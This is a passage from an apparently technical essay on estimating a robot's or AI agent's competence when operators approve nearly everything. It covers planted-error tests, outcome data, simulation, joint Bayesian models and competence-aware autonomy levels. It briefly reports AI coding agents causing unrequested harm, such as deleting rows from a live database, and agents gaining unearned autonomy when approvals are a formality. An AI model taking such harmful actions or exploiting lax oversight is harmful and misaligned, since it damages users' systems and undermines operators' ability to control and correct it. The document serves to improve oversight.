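The improvement depended on what the probes looked like. In the second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When all the probes showed one letter, students got better at finding only that letter. When a letter appeared in a fifth of the probes, students got a little better at finding it. In the third experiment, eye tracking of 32 students showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter that appeared in most of the probes, but did not inspect more of the display overall.

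The fourth experiment, with 81 students, compared probes with and without feedback. One letter appeared in 80% of the probes. Students found that letter in 78.9% of the ordinary displays that contained it, compared with 70.5% in a session without probes. For the other letter, the figures were 69.9% and 66.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain from probes was about as large without feedback as with it, so Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend telling people when they miss one. Students who got feedback were more accurate overall (75.1% compared with 68.0%), but their lead was similar in the sessions without probes, so the feedback may not have been the cause.

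An operator who often sees planted grip errors will therefore probably watch the robot's grip, and may pay no more attention than before to where it puts the crate. The catch rate for planted grip errors would then overstate how often the operator catches other errors. However, these experiments used simple letters with no features in common. Becker and colleagues think that varied probes from one broad category, such as weapons, might improve detection of the whole category, but nobody has shown this yet.

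The extra detections can also come with extra false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, simulated a screening program in which two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. They compared it with an alternative in which one person reads each image and the time saved is spent reading extra images that all contain a target. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. The readers knew about them, since a real clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

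Each of the two experiments had 34 participants, mostly students without medical training. In the first, which used letters, planted targets probably raised the hit rate and may also have raised false alarms. In the second, the target was a disk with a fuzzy edge, which looked more like a tumor and was easy to confuse with the background. Hits probably increased again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity stayed roughly the same, so the readers had mainly become more willing to report a target. Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial of the method. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the planted targets, because the alternative also removed the second reader.

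For approvals, a shift of this kind lowers both s and f. The operator in the signal detection example has a sensitivity of 2 and a catch rate of 16%. If planted errors make this person stricter, the catch rate might rise from 16% to 50%, and the share of good actions they reject from 0.1% to 2.3%. If the robot's competence stays at 0.80, the approval rate falls from 0.97 to 0.88. A company that tests its operators for one week and then uses the result to correct last year's approvals would combine an f of 0.50 with an a of 0.97. With s set to 1, it would estimate the robot's competence at 0.94.

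The measured f is valid for the period in which errors are being planted. The simplest approach is to keep planting them at a steady rate and use only the approvals from that period. A short burst of tests is not enough, since Chen and Howe note that its effect wears off within a few dozen trials.

Planting errors at a steady rate can distract the operator or take a long time. Suppose a robot with a competence of 0.97 makes 1,000 proposals, of which 30 are bad. Adding 90 planted errors raises the share of bad proposals from 3% to 11%, and the operator spends much of their attention on errors the robot didn't make. At one planted error per 100 proposals, collecting 90 takes 9,000 proposals, and the operator's reliability may have changed by then. Pooling results from several operators is faster, but it estimates only their average reliability.

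### Tests without an answer key

To plant an error, a tester must know that it is an error. For many decisions nobody can know this, because several choices are defensible. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, presents a way to test people in such cases. In a randomized trial from October 2026, 50 specialists in causal inference analyzed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to keep a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the participants didn't know it had been chosen by chance.

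On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the agent. We would expect 86% if they left 72% of the decisions to the agent and made the other 28% independently, since 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, so asking operators how carefully they judge would not replace testing them.

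A robot could do something similar by randomly proposing one of two routes that are about equally good. This shows how far an operator's verdict depends on what the robot happened to propose. If operators approve whichever route comes up, their approvals are little evidence of which is better. The test doesn't measure f, because neither route is a mistake and a sensible operator may well approve both.

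### Learning from what happens next

Outcomes provide evidence about the robot's real proposals, so the evaluator doesn't have to build a library of planted errors that the operator might recognize as fake. But if the robot carries out only the actions the operator approves, nobody sees how the rejected ones would have turned out. Banks face the same problem of selective observation with loans, since they learn whether applicants repay only if they lend to them.

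Let r be the share of approved actions that turn out to be acceptable. The approval rate is the sum of two parts, and r separates them:

c·s = a·r

(1 − c)·f = a·(1 − r)

These two equations have three unknowns. With an approval rate of 0.97 and an r of 0.82, about 795 of 1,000 proposals were good and approved, and 175 were bad and approved. The operator rejected the other 30, whose quality is unknown. If s is 1, all 30 were bad, so c is about 0.80 and f is 175/205, or about 0.85. If instead all 30 were good, c is about 0.83 and f is 1.

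So c lies between 0.795 and 0.825, without any assumption about the operator. The tally alone allowed almost any value. The width of the range is always 1 − a, the share of actions that the operator rejected. When an operator approves nearly everything, planted errors are a poor guide to competence, but outcomes are an excellent one because almost every proposal is tried. In this case, that means carrying out 175 bad actions per 1,000 proposals, which may be tolerable for a robot that fails to open doors, but not for an agent that can delete a database.

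A strict operator leaves much more unknown. If the operator approves 70% of proposals and 98% of those turn out well, the robot's competence could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.99. The same problem can occur even when the overall approval rate is high. Suppose 3% of a delivery robot's proposals are road crossings at night, and the operator rejects all of them and approves everything else. Outcomes then determine the robot's overall competence to within three percentage points, but they contain no information about how well it crosses roads at night.

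A good result also doesn't prove that the action was acceptable. A robot that crosses a road without looking will usually reach the other side. Suppose 82% of the approved actions are acceptable, 5% of these fail through bad luck, and 60% of the unacceptable ones succeed by chance. The recorded success rate is then 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.60, or 0.89. A robot that uses this rate as r and assumes that s is 1 will estimate its competence at 0.86 when it is about 0.80. The outcome is in effect another unreliable source of evidence, with its own s and f. But its errors are mostly unrelated to the operator's attention, since traffic does not depend on whether anyone read the proposal.

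### Late and missing outcomes

Some failures take time to appear. If 175 of 970 approved actions were bad, but only 40% of those failures have appeared so far, the robot's records show 70 failures. Counting the other approved actions as successes gives an r of 0.93 and, with s at 1, a competence of 0.90 instead of 0.80. The error is largest for the most recent actions, so a robot that has just taken on more work will look better than an equally competent one that has worked at a constant pace.

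The robot can handle the delay in two ways. It can count only actions that are old enough for any failure to have appeared, so its estimate always describes the past. Or it can divide the failures observed so far by the share that normally appears within that time. Here, 70/0.40 gives the correct 175. The second method is faster, but it requires a reliable record of past delays, and that record is useless for a new kind of failure.

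Other failures stay out of the record because nobody looks for them. Outcome data from May and June 2026 in Anthropic's August article illustrate the problem. A model graded the severity of harm in Claude Code sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%.

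Unlike the planted commands, this comparison concerns real work, but the percentages depend on which sessions the systems flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 63 contained serious harm, the share is 6.3%. If auto mode also had 63 such sessions, but the systems flagged more harmless ones, for a total of 2,625, the share is 2.4%. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who used it may have differed from those who didn't, or given the agent different work. The data suggest that manual approval let a good deal of harm through, but they aren't enough to calculate f or c, which both require the number of bad actions among all proposals, flagged or not.

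### Trying out rejected actions

A simulation can supply the missing number, which is how many rejected actions were good. Suppose the robot replays the 30 rejected proposals in a simulator, and 24 fail while 6 succeed. Adding these to the outcomes of the approved actions gives 801 good proposals and 199 bad ones in 1,000. The operator approved 795 of the good ones and 175 of the bad ones, so c is 0.80, s is 0.99 and f is 0.88. This gives values for all three unknowns without assuming that the operator never rejects a good action.

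Simulators make mistakes, and they may not model whatever made the operator object. If the operator objected because of an ambulance, a simulator without ambulances will show that the car could safely have kept driving. But if the operator rejected only 3% of proposals, simulator errors can change the estimate of c by at most three percentage points. They affect the estimates of s and f more. In the example, the operator's catch rate could be anywhere from 0 to 15%, depending on how many of the 30 rejected proposals were actually bad. If the operator is strict, the estimate of c also depends heavily on the simulator.

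Where an action is harmless or easy to undo, the robot can learn more by trying a rejected proposal than by simulating it. A programming agent could run a rejected command on a copy of the files, and a delivery robot could attempt a rejected door with a person standing by. The robot should pick these trials at random from the rejected proposals. If it tries only those that look safe, it will conclude that its operator rejects too many.

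Outcomes also provide a check on planted errors. In the example, at least 175 bad actions went ahead and at most 30 were stopped, so the operator caught at most 15% of the robot's real errors. If the operator catches half of the planted errors, they are too easy, too obviously fake or too unlike the robot's real ones.

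## From a joint estimate to a level of autonomy

A robot estimates its competence to decide how much checking to ask for. Competence-aware systems make that decision from the operator's feedback alone, without estimating the operator's reliability.

### Competence-aware systems

Basich and colleagues introduced these systems with their simulated delivery robot. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account, and its main example is a self-driving car with four levels of autonomy.

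| Level | What happens | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | The human drives | None |
| Verified | The car asks before each maneuver | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | The car drives and the human watches | Override or nothing |
| Unsupervised | The car drives, and nobody has to watch | Usually nothing |

The car plans its actions and their levels together, so it has to predict how the human will respond. For each situation, action and level, it learns the probability of each feedback signal. In the experiments, it estimated these probabilities with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The car then looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost, including the human's effort.

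One experiment set this cost at 10 when the human drives, 2 when the car asks first, 1 when the human supervises and 0 when the car acts alone. A disapproval added 3 and an override added 10. If the human objects 3% of the time, the average cost is 2.09 when the car asks first and 1.30 when the human supervises. Acting alone still has a cost of 0, so the car will choose it wherever it has permission.

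For each situation and action, the car may use only the levels of autonomy on a permitted list. To extend the list, the car picks a neighboring level, favoring those with a low estimated cost, and asks the human for permission to try it. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

They define competence as the level with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the human responds. They prove that the car will eventually operate at this level everywhere, under these assumptions:

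- There is one human, whose responses to a given action in a given situation have fixed probabilities.
- The car keeps getting feedback on every action in every situation.
- It can reach the best level one step at a time, through levels the human allows.
- It stops exploring once more feedback is unlikely to change its choice.

The proof uses the law of large numbers to show that, with enough feedback, the car's predictions match the human's actual response rates, whether the human is careful or careless. Basich and colleagues also prove that the car never uses a level the human would forbid, but this offers no protection if the human allows everything.

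They tested the system on a simulated map of Amherst, Massachusetts, with simulated humans whose "consistency", the share of the time they followed fixed rules about what to accept, was 0.8, 0.9 or 1. The rest of the time, they picked a signal at random. The car reached the best level in every situation it could encounter, though it needed roughly twice as many signals at a consistency of 0.8. On one fixed route, fewer than 40 signals were enough to lower its average cost. In a second task, overtaking an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane, it needed slightly more than 100.

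None of these simulated humans was lenient. A random choice between approval and disapproval is right half the time, so a consistency of 0.8 means s is 0.90 and f is only 0.10. A fourth human, who started at a consistency of 0.6 and improved with each trip, had an f of at most 0.20. The experiments also simulated the human's permission for the top level, which the car got if the predicted chance of an override was below 15% on the map or below 5% in the overtaking task. An operator who lets 97% of actions through, good or bad, would meet both conditions.

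### The operator as the standard

Basich and colleagues have good reasons to define competence by the human's feedback. This definition avoids an arbitrary performance threshold. People also know about dangers that the robot can't sense, such as black ice, and the robot can follow a limit without knowing the reason for it.

The best argument is that the operator often has the authority to say what is acceptable. One of the simulated drivers takes over when the car waits too long behind an obstacle with another vehicle behind it. Waiting may be safe, but a person is entitled to decide that their car shouldn't hold up traffic. Similarly, if a homeowner doesn't want a robot in the bedroom, nobody needs to check whether the homeowner is right. In such cases the operator's verdict determines what is acceptable, so it makes little sense to ask for its error rate.

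Operators can also seem unreliable because the robot describes the situation badly. Suppose a robot can push doors open but can't pull them open, and has no feature for the difference. A careful operator who approves only the doors it can push will seem to the robot to answer at random. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2020) uses the feedback to find missing features. The later version looks for situations in which the robot can't predict the feedback, and adds the unused feature that best separates the responses. With three simulated drivers in the overtaking task, it reached the best level of autonomy in all or nearly all the situations it visited after fewer than 50 feedback signals.

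Authority doesn't extend to everything, however. Operators who would have rejected a proposal if they had read it haven't really exercised their authority by pressing "approve". Nor does an operator's permission to cross a road make the crossing safe for the robot. Basich and colleagues explicitly assume that the human understands the robot well enough to stop any action it can't perform, which means that f is zero for failures of this kind. They suggest training operators and giving them standard criteria, but someone still has to measure whether this works.

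A robot should therefore need both permission and evidence of competence. The operator's verdict is enough to establish permission, but judging competence requires an estimate that allows for the operator's mistakes.

### A joint model

The joint model has a separate competence c for each kind of situation, and an s and f for each operator that can change over time. Each piece of evidence has a probability under the model:

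| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The operator approved a proposal | c·s + (1 − c)·f |
| The operator rejected a proposal | c·(1 − s) + (1 − c)·(1 − f) |
| The operator approved a planted error | f |
| The operator approved a planted good proposal | s |
| The operator approved an action that proved acceptable | c·s |
| The operator approved an action that proved unacceptable | (1 − c)·f |

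Once the outcome of an approved action is known, one of the last two lines replaces the first, so that the approval doesn't count twice. If luck affects outcomes, the model needs two more parameters: g, the chance that an acceptable action succeeds, and h, the chance that an unacceptable one does. The probability of an approval followed by success is then c·s·g + (1 − c)·f·h. If several operators judge the same proposal, the probabilities of their judgments multiply within each term, as in the Dawid-Skene model.

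To allow for drift, the model can let the log-odds of f, ln(f/(1 − f)), take a small random step each day. A step of 0.2 would raise f from 0.85 to 0.87. The larger the typical step, the faster old tests lose their value. If a whole team may decline together, the model needs a shared step for the team as well as a separate step for each member. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) has a simpler form of drift, in which a drone operator's accuracy stays constant until fatigue passes a threshold and then falls by a fixed factor.

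The posterior is how likely each combination of values is after the evidence. It equals the prior multiplied by the probabilities of all the evidence, rescaled to sum to one.

### The closest published systems

No published robot system appears to estimate all of this together. The nearest is probably the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021), which learns how to act while using EM to estimate each trainer's "consistency", the probability that their feedback is right. The task's rewards provide evidence from outside the feedback, and a decay factor gives old evidence less weight. In a small version of Pac-Man, the method correctly estimated the consistency of eight simulated trainers, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

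However, like the single ability score in GLAD, one consistency score can't represent leniency. If a trainer approves everything, the update formula sets their consistency to the estimated probability that the approved action was the best one. This trainer will therefore seem more reliable as the agent's estimate of its own competence rises.

Other systems estimate how well a person performs rather than how well they judge. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, by Costen, Rigter and colleagues, considers a drone that either a human or an autopilot can fly. The human takes a good photo 90% of the time when alert and 30% when tired, and the autopilot does so 60% of the time. The system can't observe fatigue, but it can infer it from the photos. If the human is initially equally likely to be alert or tired, one bad photo lowers the probability of "alert" to 12.5%, and one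 good photo raises it to 75%. In simulations, inferring fatigue this way used less fuel than assuming that it sets in after a fixed number of steps. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, by Costen, Gautier and colleagues, considers several robots that share one such operator.

This would be a good way to track an operator's attention, but approvals don't come with anything like a good or bad photo, so they would have to be scored against planted errors or outcomes. *When To Seek Help* (2024) also models a hidden operator state, trust. It infers whether trust is high or low from the human's actions and uses this to decide when to ask for assistance. But trust is different from accuracy, since a trusting operator may leave the robot alone whether or not the robot is right.

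### The estimate at a 97% approval rate

Assume that the operator never rejects a good action, so s is 1, and that every value of c and f from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. The approval equation then becomes

(1 − c)·(1 − f) = 1 − a

A 97% approval rate fixes this product at 0.03 but not its two factors. A grid is enough to calculate the posterior:

1. List many evenly spaced values of c and f, and form every pair.
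2. For each pair, multiply the probabilities of all the approvals, rejections and test results.
3. Divide by the total, so that the results sum to one.
4. Add up the results for each value of c, and cut off 5% at each end to get a 90% interval.

These are the intervals when the robot has enough approvals to know that a is 0.97:

| Evidence besides the approvals | 90% interval for c |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16–0.96 |
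| 20 planted errors, 17 approved | 0.38–0.89 |
| 200 planted errors, 170 approved | 0.73–0.84 |
| 100 approved actions checked, 82 acceptable | 0.73–0.85 |
| 20 planted errors, 3 approved | 0.95–0.97 |

The first interval is already 0.16 to 0.96 after 1,000 proposals, and more approvals don't narrow it. The robot's share of bad actions is as likely to be between 3% and 17% as between 17% and 100%. A robot that counted each approval as a success and each rejection as a failure would get an interval of 0.96 to 0.98 from the same 1,000 verdicts.

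Here, checking 100 approved actions is about as informative as planting 200 errors, as long as the checks are accurate and the actions are chosen at random.

With only 1,000 proposals, the third interval widens to 0.69–0.86 because a is less certain. Drift widens it too. If each new planted error reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 2%, the decay Yamagata and colleagues used for their estimates, the evidence never amounts to more than about 50 planted errors. If operators approve 85% of them, the interval can't become much narrower than 0.60–0.87, however long the testing continues.

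### Granting autonomy by the lower end

A cautious rule is to grant more autonomy only if the lower end of the interval reaches the required competence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for AI agents in companies. Its method chooses the cheapest policy for sending cases to human review, freezes it, and tests it on new cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target. If a company changes the policy after the test, it must test the policy again on new cases, because otherwise it could keep adjusting the policy until it passed by luck.

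The calculation also includes the reviewers' success rate. Suppose an agent handles 60% of cases alone and gets 80% of those right, and the target is 76% overall. The agent's own cases contribute 48 points, so reviewers must get 70% of the remaining cases right to supply the other 28 points. Chatrath and colleagues report this break-even value, allowing for sampling error, so that a company can check whether its reviewers are good enough. If the company has measured the reviewers' success rate, the cautious choice is to use the lower bound of that estimate too.

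The two override thresholds from the experiments with competence-aware systems can serve as examples for a robot. c must be at least 0.85 if at most 15% of actions may be bad, and at least 0.95 if at most 5% may be. A 97% approval rate meets both thresholds. The lower end of the interval meets neither in the first four rows of the table, but meets both in the last row.

The decision can also differ between situations. Suppose the operator who approved 170 of 200 planted errors approves 99% of the robot's proposals at doors and 90% at road crossings. Assume that f is the same in both situations and that there are enough proposals of each kind to know the approval rates.

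| Situation | Approval rate | 90% interval for c | Autonomy by approval rate | Autonomy by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 0.99 | 0.91–0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| Road crossings | 0.90 | 0.09–0.47 | Yes | No |

The required competence here is 0.85. Counting approvals would let the robot cross roads alone, even though it probably gets most crossings wrong. The joint estimate still lets it open doors without asking.

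If the interval is wide and extends above the threshold, as in the first two lines of the earlier table, the robot's owner should test the operator or check outcomes. If the whole interval is below the threshold, the owner should improve the robot. After the robot gains autonomy, someone must keep checking a sample of its actions, because it no longer gets approvals that could reveal a decline.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) estimates how often a human overrides a robot that hasn't asked for help. If overrides are rare, it recommends not relying on the human to step in, and perhaps alerting them. A competence-aware system treats the same low rate as a reason for more autonomy.

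Caution has a little experimental support. *HARPS* (2021) simulated a person helping a robot search for targets, and varied both the person's accuracy and the accuracy the robot assumed. The assumed accuracy had no clear effect on average, but pessimistic assumptions did slightly better in some combinations.

### What the mistakes cost

Too much caution wastes people's time. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Two of them were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a reliability of 76%, the first needed humans to review 39.2% of cases, while the second needed only 29.6%. The second system's stated confidence was a better guide to which cases needed review. A hospital using the first system would need 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases.

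The approval rate is useful for deciding whether a particular operator's checks are worth the time they take. If s is 1, every rejection stops a bad action. Suppose a check takes one minute and a bad action takes 20 minutes to repair. At a 3% rejection rate, each check saves 0.6 minutes of repairs on average, so the checks aren't worth making, whatever the robot's competence.

But the robot may still need checks. If c is 0.80, its mistakes waste 4 minutes per proposal without the operator and 3.4 with them. Someone who caught every error would save 4 minutes for each minute spent checking, so it makes sense to replace the careless check with a better one. If c is 0.97, even a perfect checker would save only 0.6 minutes for each minute spent checking, and the owner can drop the checks. A competence-aware system that looked only at the rejection rate would treat these two robots alike.

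An agent can also have unearned autonomy before anyone grants it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its official level. This matters because companies accept less reliable systems when a human reviews their work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Such an agent would fail 100 of every 1,000 tasks, and an operator who catches 15% of errors would miss 85 of those failures.

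The joint estimate can also harm operators, because it gives each of them a score. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that managers could use low scores to "inform (or replace)" trainers, though they add that the task setup may be at fault. Scores from short tests are also noisy. Suppose ten operators each have a 50% chance of catching any bad action, and each is tested on 20 planted errors. Each operator has a 13% chance of catching seven or fewer, and there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the ten will, so a manager who replaces the lowest scorer would be replacing someone as skilled as the rest.

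A robot can also blame operators for someone else's behavior. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, studied a robot that asks people in nearby offices where it is. In a simulation with two helpers who were available 70% and 40% of the time, the robot estimated their availability at 67% and 41%. But when nobody answers, the robot can't be sure whose office it is at, so it divides the blame among everyone it might have asked. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who is always available will therefore get part of the blame for a colleague who never is.

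An operator who works nights, when errors are harder to see, may get an unfairly low score if the model assumes that errors are equally visible on every shift. Giving operators the same mix of planted errors and reporting an interval for each catch rate would make the scores fairer. The robot can also give a low-scoring operator's approvals less weight without a manager seeing the score.
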